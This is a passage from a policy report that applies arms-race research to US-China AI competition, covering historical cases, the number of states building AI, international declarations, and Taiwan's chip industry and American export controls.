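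Rider's later article, *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013), treats a race as a costly way for states to learn about each other. It finds that races are most likely when the stakes are high and uncertainty is great, as in territorial rivalries or soon after a new leader takes office. New leaders may want to prove themselves at home, which would fit the domestic explanation, or foreign governments may not yet know how they will behave. If seeking votes were the main cause, one might expect more races to begin shortly before elections than shortly after.

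These findings are the best statistical evidence for the territorial explanation. But rivals that dispute territory differ from other rivals in ways that are hard to measure. Many are neighbours with armies on a shared border, while an ocean separates the United States from China. A territorial dispute is also not always enough to start a race. In the 1980s the United States and China disagreed about Taiwan, but the United States still sold China military equipment because both countries regarded the Soviet Union as the greater danger.

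Racing may be sensible for rivals with a serious territorial dispute. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser treats a race as dangerous only when a state has a better way to protect itself than arming.

### Whether races lead to war

Researchers have argued about whether arms races lead to war for much longer than about what starts them. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that arms races nearly always ended in war. Critics objected that they could not reproduce Wallace's measure of a race, and that most of the evidence came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate pairs of countries. In 1983 Diehl recalculated the figures with a different measure and found only a small difference between disputes with and without arms races, which could easily be due to chance. In 1997 Susan Sample compared several measures and sets of disputes, and concluded that arms races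 are associated with escalation, but far less strongly than Wallace had thought. The table includes one of Sample's comparisons, for disputes involving major powers.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

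If arms races made no difference, a gap as large as Sample's would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000. Even so, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars.

All three studies began with disputes that had already broken out, so they left out any race that prevented one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison 2005) corrected this by identifying races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 and then checking what followed. It found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign that they deterred either. This is evidence against the hope that an AI race would keep the peace by making both sides cautious, at least if AI affects rivals the way the ships and armies in the data did.

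Rivals may also arm because they expect to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, urged researchers to test whether arms races cause war directly, cause it indirectly, or merely accompany it. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model that separates the start of a dispute from its escalation, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl later found that races tend to come in the middle and late stages of a rivalry, and raise the risk of war only in the late stages. By then the two states may have many other reasons to fight.

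### Territory, alliances, rivalry and arms together

John Vasquez's "steps to war" theory holds that states often respond to territorial disputes by forming alliances and arming, which makes their opponents more hostile and more likely to do the same. Senese and Vasquez tested this in *The Steps to War* (2008) on disputes from 1816 to 2001 and found that the risk of war rises as these factors accumulate.

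A territorial dispute has an estimated 15% chance of ending in war, compared with 9% for a dispute over policy. If the two states are also long-standing rivals, the chance rises to 45%. Adding outside alliances raises it to 65%, and adding an arms race raises it to 90%. The arms race therefore accounts for 25 points, although each factor's share depends on the order in which one adds them. Vasquez's *The Probability of War, 1816-1992* finds the same pattern, with lower risks throughout, among pairs of states that mostly disputed matters other than territory. It also finds that outside alliances are the weakest factor.

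It would be a mistake to put the risk of war between the United States and China near 90%, even though they have a long rivalry, a dispute over Taiwan and a race in AI, and the United States has several allies in the region. Of the 2,034 disputes that Vasquez examined in 2001, only 102 became wars, and several of those were part of the same war. Few disputes combined all the factors, so the highest estimates rest on a small number of cases.

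Slantchev (2009), in a review of *The Steps to War*, objects that some of the book's tests ignore whether two states armed before or after they fought. Slantchev also suggests that aggressive nationalist leaders may use a territorial claim as a pretext, or that leaders who expect a war may make a territorial claim to win support for it. In either case, domestic politics would explain some of the apparent effect of territory. *The Steps to War* does answer the objection that territory matters only because neighbours are able to fight. It found that sharing a border made disputes more common but less likely to become wars, and that territorial claims raised the risk of war most between states that were not neighbours.

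In *Anticipating War?* (2016), Sample examines the objection that states arm because they foresee a war. Sample concludes from historical analysis that states do foresee wars, but that this is too obvious to explain much in continuing territorial conflicts. A government with an unresolved claim always knows it might have to fight, so foresight doesn't explain why it fights in one year and not another.

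Nuclear weapons make it even harder to apply these results to the present. Senese and Vasquez (2005), in *Assessing the Steps to War*, found full support for the theory from 1816 to 1945 but only partial support from 1946 to 1992. Sample likewise found a link between arms races and war among major powers only before 1945. Nuclear deterrence may explain the change, but nuclear-armed states have fought each other too rarely for us to be sure. The clearest candidate for a war between them is the 1999 territorial conflict between India and Pakistan over Kargil.

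### The Washington Conference of 1921 and 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan each planned large fleets of new battleships. Nine governments met in Washington from November 1921 to February 1922 to discuss naval limits and disputes in the Pacific and East Asia. On the first day, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 built or planned ships.

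Five of the nine countries signed a treaty limiting battleships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. They also agreed to build no new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American total and settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made it much harder for their fleets to operate near Japan. Japan accepted the same restriction on several of its own islands, among them Taiwan, then a Japanese colony. Hughes also had an advantage because American codebreakers had secretly read the telegram in which Tokyo told its delegates that they could accept 60%.

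Other agreements dealt with the disputes behind the race. Britain ended its alliance with Japan, which had worried Washington. Both countries joined the United States and France in promising to respect each other's Pacific islands. All nine governments promised to respect China's sovereignty, and Japan separately agreed to return former German territory in Shandong to China.

The Washington Naval Conference is the best historical example of an arms agreement helped by concessions on other issues. Japan could accept fewer ships because the other powers also agreed to limit their bases near its shores. But the powers were mostly trading things they controlled, and they kept many of their privileges in China despite the objections of Chinese delegates. An American bargain with Beijing over Taiwan would be harder because the United States does not control the island.

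The battleship treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have. France had resisted tight limits on submarines. Navies soon competed in cruisers instead. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to these smaller ships, but France and Italy could not agree on their relative strength and stayed out of that part of the deal. The three therefore added an "escalator clause", which let any of them exceed its limits if a country outside the agreement built enough ships to threaten it. A similar clause might let Washington and Beijing limit AI without waiting for every other developer, though a government could also use it as an excuse to race.

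Japan ended the system when it demanded equality and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. Many of its naval officers saw the lower ratio as a humiliation, and a nationalist had shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in 1930, a few months after the government accepted the new limits. In 1931 Japan's army had seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, despite the promise made in Washington. Territory and domestic politics therefore did more to destroy the agreement than the number of signatories did.

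Domestic politics had helped to create the agreement. The US Congress was reluctant to pay for the planned fleet, and the navy was taking about a third of Japan's national budget. Battleships cost governments money and earned nothing, so limiting them saved money, whereas limiting AI would cost companies revenue and might slow economic growth. Foreign governments could also count battleships, which took years to build.

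### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Many Americans concluded that the United States had fallen behind. In 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within two or three years of deploying its first ones.

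American forecasts of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have in 1961 fell as the evidence improved. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000, against 70 for the United States. An official estimate in February 1960 was that 140 to 200 would be on launchers by the middle of 1961. By September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the estimate was 10 to 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, while the United States had several dozen, as well as missiles on submarines.

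John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap as a senator in 1958 and again in his 1960 presidential campaign, when he won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American spy planes had found no large deployment of Soviet missiles, but he would not reveal the secret flights to prove it. Eisenhower could not run for a third term and had less to gain from appearing tough, which is consistent with the domestic explanation.

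Events after the election are better evidence of the role of domestic politics than the campaign itself. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House quickly played down the remark. In October a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was well ahead. The administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara told Kennedy that about 1,000 was the fewest Congress would accept without a political fight. If that account is right, domestic politics kept the buildup going after the original threat had disappeared.

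The United States had other reasons to build missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American planners could not know how many the Soviet Union would have in five years. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Kennedy may also have believed there was a missile gap, since official estimates had predicted one. It is even harder to show that the issue won him the 1960 election, because the result was so close that other factors, such as the economy or his Catholicism, could have decided it.

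The false alarm still had consequences abroad. Once the Americans had revealed their lead, Khrushchev had more reason to look for a quick way to reduce it, which was probably one of his motives for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

Satellites settled the argument about missiles within about a year. An AI gap could be harder to disprove, though the public evidence is better than it was in 1958. Published tests put American models ahead, so a politician who claimed that China already had a large lead would have to argue that its best models were secret. A politician could more easily warn that China is about to catch up, which voters would find much harder to check.

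### Nuclear arms control with a third power

Washington and Moscow negotiated nuclear limits from the 1970s to 2010 without China, whose arsenal was small enough to leave out. In 1986 the United States had about 23,000 warheads, the Soviet Union about 40,000 and China a little over 200. By January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the United States had about 3,700, Russia about 4,300 and China about 600. China's arsenal had grown from 1% of the American one to 16%, and the Pentagon expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

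As the theory predicts, China became a problem for the two leading powers only as it began to catch up. In 2019 the United States left a 1987 treaty with Moscow that banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It said it was leaving mainly because Russia had broken the treaty, but American officials also complained that China was free to build these missiles because it had never signed.

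The next dispute was over New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join the talks and set out Chinese flags in front of empty seats at a meeting in Vienna. A senior Chinese diplomat, Fu Cong, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. Russia said that if China had to join, Britain and France should too. President Biden dropped the demand for China to join in 2021 and extended the treaty with Russia for five years.

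The arithmetic of a three-way deal is awkward if governments insist on matching their combined rivals. Let a, b and c be the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. Washington would want a to be at least b + c, and Moscow, if it feared both of the others, would want b to be at least a + c. Adding the two conditions gives

0 ≥ 2c,

so both can be satisfied only if China has no weapons at all. Two powers can agree on equal numbers, but three cannot each equal the other two together.

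Deterrence requires enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, not this kind of equality. For that reason, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, argued in 2023 that the United States did not have to outnumber Russia and China combined. Later that year, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress was more cautious and called for changes to the size of the American force, its make-up or both to deal with two nuclear rivals at once. The disagreement is relevant to AI because a third developer need not prevent a limit if governments only need to be able to defend themselves, but no limit can satisfy even two governments that each need to be ahead of everyone.

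New START also had problems unrelated to China. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but the two countries did not agree on a new treaty, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. China's growing arsenal made a replacement harder to negotiate, but much of the damage to arms control between the United States and Russia had already come from the war in Ukraine.

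Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that their joint declaration covered dialogue on nuclear risks and stated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used nearly the same words in 1985, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly repeated them in January 2022. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) lists nuclear risks among the subjects the leaders agreed on, but they set no limits on their arsenals. Still, China's participation in a three-way declaration is some progress, because it had refused to attend nuclear arms talks in 2020.

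China's refusal in 2020 may have had less to do with the number of states than it seems. Fu Cong objected to China having to accept limits while the United States was far ahead, not to the involvement of three countries. Japan had come to resent its 60% in much the same way. Beijing could make the same objection to a limit on AI that preserved an American lead, even if the United States and China were the only countries building it.

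## How many states are building advanced AI, and what they sign

Only the United States and China clearly have advanced AI, but dozens of other governments are funding their own models or computing power. The number of competitors is either two or about thirty, depending on what a state must be able to do to count as one. The theoretical work favours a strict count, because a state close to the leaders adds much more danger than one that is years behind.

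### Four ways to count

| What a state needs | How many states have it |
|---|---|
| A notable model released in 2025 | At least six |
| A data centre specialised for AI | 32 |
| A publicly funded sovereign AI programme | About two dozen besides the United States and China |
| The ability to build a leading model without American or Chinese chips | None |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that uses Epoch AI's records, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. The United States produced 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong one each. The chart covers only selected places, so a few other states may belong on the list. Epoch AI also counts models as notable if they are highly cited or historically important, not only if they advance the state of the art, so some of the six states may have nothing near the frontier.

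AI computing power is concentrated in the United States and China. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. But in a sample of about 500 AI supercomputers that Epoch AI studied that year, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. The sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners often keep their machines secret.

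Governments own or co-own a growing number of AI supercomputers. By 2025, China had 85 of these state-backed machines, Europe and Central Asia had 44, North America had 41, and the rest of East Asia and the Pacific had 27, according to Stanford HAI. Latin America had eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two. These counts overstate Europe's strength because the machines vary widely in size and private companies own most of the world's large-scale capacity.

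Sovereign AI, a state's programme to control its own models or computing power, has no agreed threshold for what counts. Sixteen European Union members host publicly funded "AI factories", supercomputers with support for local developers. Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also have substantial programmes, bringing the total to about two dozen states.

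No third state can yet train a leading model without American or Chinese chips. Companies in South Korea, Japan and Britain design AI chips, but nobody has used those chips to train a leading model. Even American chips depend on factories in Taiwan.

### What four programmes still depend on

South Korea leads the middle powers (states with real influence on AI other than the United States and China) in the number of notable AI models, although one company, LG, made four of its five. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete for about 530 billion won ($390 million) of support, and planned to eliminate the weaker ones over time. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by the internet company Naver, which had used a component of a Chinese model, for failing its independence test. The government sets no such test for hardware, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than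 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies. Nvidia in turn depends on memory chips from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung.

The UAE has money, energy and a family of AI models called Falcon. In May 2025 it announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of five gigawatts, one of which is for a project with OpenAI. It needs American export licences to fill the campus with advanced chips. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, the Emirati company behind the campus.

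France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in February 2025, most of it from private and foreign investors, including €30–50 billion from the UAE. Public money has been far scarcer. Stanford HAI found about $320 million of French public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024. Mistral's data centre near Paris was designed for 18,000 Nvidia chips.

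India approved a five-year AI programme in 2024 worth about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). It gives companies and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 chips, nearly all of them imported. In April 2025 the government chose a start-up called Sarvam to build a national language model. India was not listed among the places that produced a notable model that year. South Asia had released 21 models of any kind by the end of 2025, compared with 1,618 in the United States and 849 in China.

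American companies are also building much of what governments describe as national infrastructure. OpenAI has partnerships for its Stargate data centres in the UAE, Britain, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway, and Nvidia offers "AI factories" through local telecommunications companies. These projects give the host countries more computing power but tie those countries more closely to the United States. Aarne and Petrie's argument that the number of mutually distrustful groups matters more than the number of states applies here, because most of the two dozen programmes add customers and allies to the American side. Few could become a third competitor soon.

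### How downloadable models lower the cost of entry

Developers usually train a language model first on an enormous amount of text, which takes most of the computing power, and then to follow instructions, reason or work in a particular language. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of both stages for free and can repeat or extend the second.

Several national projects have started by building on another developer's model. The UAE's K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, is built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Sarvam based an early model on one from Mistral, and Singapore's national programme built a version of its SEA-LION model on Qwen. Good data can also make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90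 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Open weights spread the ability to use near-frontier AI much faster than the ability to build it. A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has a model about three months behind the best proprietary ones, even if it could not have built anything comparable. It still needs chips to run the model, and it would fall further behind if Chinese companies stopped releasing new models.

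If other states mostly adapt American and Chinese models, an agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit their own developers would slow everyone, without dozens of other signatures. But neither government could take back a model that people had already downloaded, so a limit on dangerous uses would have to cover every country where people run such models. Having more states involved therefore makes a limit on uses harder to agree on, though it does not yet have that effect on a limit on building.

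### A third competitor made of many states

Some researchers want middle powers to reach the AI frontier together. Uppsala University (2026) argues that, alone, these states must either depend on foreign systems or limit their use and risk falling "irreversibly behind". It proposes a multinational partnership instead. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) sets out how one might work. Members would bring leading researchers home, pool specialised data and share the expensive first stage of training. They would bet on approaches that need less computing power than the leaders use, and sell to industries that value reliability.

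The computing figures suggest that this would be hard. In Epoch AI's sample, all countries other than the United States and China combined had less computing capacity than China alone, and companies with other plans own most of that capacity. Europe is making a smaller attempt. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a non-profit research project, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in early 2026. The Brussels think tank CFG welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI Initiative* but warned that it would need strong leadership and security.

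A successful partnership would reduce the number of separate programmes but might still make the race more dangerous, because it would put a third competitor close behind the leaders. But a partnership of American allies would presumably be less hostile to Washington than Beijing is. It could also make a binding promise to stop if the two leaders did, though the Oxford blueprint's case for catching up and the partners' investors would both make that promise harder.

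### Who signed and who refused

Since 2023, governments have agreed on several international texts about AI, none legally binding. Three came from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military use of AI.

| Text | Countries | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Use military AI responsibly and in line with international law |
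| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Recognise the risks of frontier models and cooperate on research |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Practical guidance, including human control over nuclear weapons |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | Open, inclusive and ethical AI, and a global dialogue |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35, later 45 | No | No | 20 principles on responsibility, testing and training |
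| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20, later 26 | No | No | Mandatory testing, and exploring an international institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six, later nine | No | No | Common tests, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms |

The European Union signed the Bletchley text as well, and the European Commission joined the Call for Control.

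The Call for Control began with Norway and Finland. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask for independent evaluation of companies' models before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The first signatories included Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that the number of countries had risen to 26 within days.

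The Paris Call asks more of companies and less of governments. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

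Signatories of the Paris Call promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models that they control, including during training, and to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text sets no shared limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA thought it was too weak. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. No Chinese company is listed among those that signed or those that did not.

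### Whether bigger forums produce weaker texts

Agreements with more signatories seem at first to make vaguer commitments. The New Delhi declaration has the most signatories and some of the vaguest commitments, while the two most specific texts on frontier models have far fewer signatories. The 2025 Paris summit had twice as many signatories as Bletchley and did less about safety. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed earlier that the Paris summit would define red lines, which are levels of risk that would require an international response. The summit did not define them.

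The connection could also run the other way, with demanding texts attracting fewer signatures. Britain's behaviour doesn't fit well with the idea that every additional government weakens a text, because it refused to sign in Paris in 2025 on the grounds that the declaration was too vague about global governance and national security. The Paris Call also became slightly stronger as it gained signatories. The Canadian version says that results are urgent in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version, with three more countries, adds verification, though one added word is very little evidence.

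The summits on military AI are a better comparison, because they covered the same subject and produced similarly modest texts. Over 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 states attending the A Coruña summit signed at first. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 about three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Nothing suggests that the A Coruña text was much more demanding than the Seoul one. Its request that states share information on their oversight applied only "where consistent with national security".

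Whether the United States and China endorse a text has depended more on their governments' preferences than on the size of the meeting. Joe Biden's administration endorsed the texts from The Hague, Bletchley and Seoul. Under Donald Trump, the United States refused those from Paris and A Coruña and stayed out of both frontier-model calls, but joined the largest group of all in accepting the mild New Delhi declaration. China joined at The Hague, Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not in Seoul, where the text mentioned control over nuclear weapons.

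At A Coruña, 48 states other than the United States and China also declined to sign at first. Some may have followed Washington or Beijing, and some had their own rivals to think about. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem there as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear that they will restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. He named Russia as well as China, which gives some support to the claim that additional military powers make restraint harder.

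Still, the explanation based on the number of states predicts that states will refuse to sign because of third countries, and neither refusal in Paris was for that reason. The American vice-president, JD Vance, complained about excessive regulation, and Britain complained about a lack of substance.

### Wars between lesser powers

States that will never build a leading model may still affect the race by using military AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether wars that are not between great powers, including civil and proxy wars, make great-power conflict, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI more likely or more harmful.

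Kempkey and colleagues link smaller wars to great-power conflict in three ways. Great powers may enter a war on opposite sides. Smaller wars may also damage trust and information between them. Armies may test AI in battle and share what they learn, which shows other governments what the technology can do and gives them a reason to hurry. Kempkey and colleagues say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. They think these wars probably speed up competition in military AI, but whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

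For direct escalation, they multiply four quantities: the rate of smaller wars, the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody manages to defuse. They do not put numbers on the formula, but an invented example shows how it behaves. Suppose there are 60 wars a year, 10% involve great powers on both sides, 5% of those escalate dangerously and governments defuse 95% of the escalations. The expected number of great-power wars is then

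60 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.015 a year.

If governments defuse only 90%, the result doubles to 0.03, so a small decline in crisis management does as much harm as doubling the number of wars. This is why the paper warns about AI systems that leave leaders less time to decide, and about fake images and messages that make it harder to know what happened. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

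The evidence that skills spread is better than the evidence that AI does. Criminal cartels in Mexico carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, and some of their members reportedly went to Ukraine for drone training. But the attacks increased before those reports, and Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that what has spread so far is human skill. They judge the direction of each effect but not its size, and their judgements depend on smaller states and armed groups getting capable AI. The paper gives a plausible reason why the number of states using military AI could intensify the race, but the race centres on general-purpose models, which differ from drones and targeting software.

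### Mediators and rule-makers

If the race has only two serious contestants, other states may be more useful as outsiders than as competitors, and some can help the two sides talk. At the A Coruña summit, the UN's disarmament research institute discussed working with an unofficial dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington (UNIDIR, 2026). Such talks let experts try out definitions and proposals that their governments are not ready to put forward, but they do little good if neither government wants an agreement.

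Other states can also set rules for companies without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. The rules cover foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Three large American companies also signed the Paris Call after their government had refused to. The EU rules cannot stop a secret government programme or a model that a company keeps for its own use, but they can make some safety work a normal part of selling AI for both American and Chinese developers.

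Dependence on American chips limits how hard middle powers can push the United States. A country that needs Nvidia's chips has reason to avoid a quarrel with the government that licenses their export. The UAE signed the Call for Control anyway, but the call required little of the United States directly. It would be harder for such a state to make access to its market, energy or data centres conditional on safety rules that the United States opposed.

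## Taiwan in the record: chips, military planning and suspended talks

The dispute over Taiwan could affect AI through the chips made on the island, preparations for a war over it, and talks that Beijing breaks off in protest. Showing that the dispute contributes to the AI race requires evidence that it makes Washington or Beijing build AI faster, or makes it harder for them to agree to slow down.

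### What American companies buy in Taiwan

Taiwan's TSMC is the world's leading foundry company, meaning that it makes chips designed by other companies. The common claim that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips comes from an estimate by the Boston Consulting Group and an American trade association that the island had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors in 2019. Their 2024 report put the share at 69% for 2022, with the rest in South Korea, and forecast 47% for Taiwan and 28% for the United States by 2032. AI depends on Taiwan more than the later figures suggest, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, including those of Nvidia, AMD and Google.

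American companies buy much more than processors from Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) reports that Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. AMD's rival system uses Taiwanese companies to package its chips and assemble its servers. OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño. A new foundry in the United States would therefore replace only one part of what these companies get from Taiwan.

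### How much Arizona can replace

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Phoenix, Arizona, where it broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that only the first factory is making chips in volume so far. The table compares Arizona's schedule with Taiwan's. The names in the first column refer to generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

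| Generation | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nanometres | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| 3 nanometres | Late 2022 | Second half of 2027 (target) |
| 2 nanometres | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) |

The processors in Vera Rubin are made with a 3-nanometre process, so TSMC's Arizona factories cannot make them before the second half of 2027. TSMC completed the shell of its second factory there in 2025, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected the machines to start arriving only in the last quarter of 2026. Engineers then have to get the line working reliably, and each customer has to test its own designs on it.

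AI chips also need packaging, which joins processors and fast memory into one unit. When TSMC began making Nvidia's previous generation of AI chips in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for this step. It started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not announced which chips the plant will package or when.

President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip-manufacturing business by 2029. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that TSMC had 16 factories and packaging plants planned or under construction in Taiwan and that the United States could never match that, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). In 2025, when TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona, it said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips would eventually be there. The plan has since grown, which should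 raise that share, but most of the newest production would probably still be in Taiwan in 2029.

The evidence of American dependence on Taiwan is among the best available on this subject. It shows that the AI race gives Washington a reason to care about Taiwan, but not that the dispute over Taiwan causes the race. Nvidia would still want to sell its chips, and both governments would still want advanced AI, even if Taiwan's status had been settled decades ago.

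### American export controls and their reasons

If the dispute over Taiwan drives the race, one might expect American export controls to mention Taiwan or to tighten when tension there rises. The United States began restricting chipmaking equipment for China in 2019 and AI chips in 2022, and it tightened the controls in each of the next three years (CNAS 2025). Since late 2025 it has both tightened and loosened them.

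| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| October 2023 | Widened the limits and covered Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Extended the controls to more goods made outside the United States |
| January 2025 | Capped chip exports to most of the world, a rule it abandoned in May |
| November 2025 | Suspended for a year a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies |
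| January 2026 | Allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China |
| November 2026 | Limited Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres |

The official reasons concern China's military power in general. The October 2022 rule, in the Federal Register (2022), notes that China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030. It warns that China's armed forces use advanced computing to make faster decisions, plan logistics, run autonomous systems and design weapons. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added that China wanted AI models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules.)

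Officials gave almost the same reason for loosening the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the need to keep America's technological superiority, yet it lets companies apply to sell the H200 to China. A company may ship at most one chip to China for every two of the same product it ships to American customers. It must also certify that the Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity from American buyers. Because TSMC makes nearly all such chips, this condition in effect rations production in Taiwan.

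The latest rule restricts Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is meant to make it harder for them to train advanced models. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November 2026, days after a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive and three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. American officials prepared for a possible Chinese response, according to *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

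None of these reasons is about Taiwan, and the timing of the rules does not closely follow events there. The first rule came two months after a crisis over the island, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan gave a broader motive: the United States needed as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Washington tightened the rules again in October 2023, when relations with China were improving ahead of a summit. In late December 2025, China held large military exercises around Taiwan, and about two weeks later the United States made it easier to sell AI chips to China.

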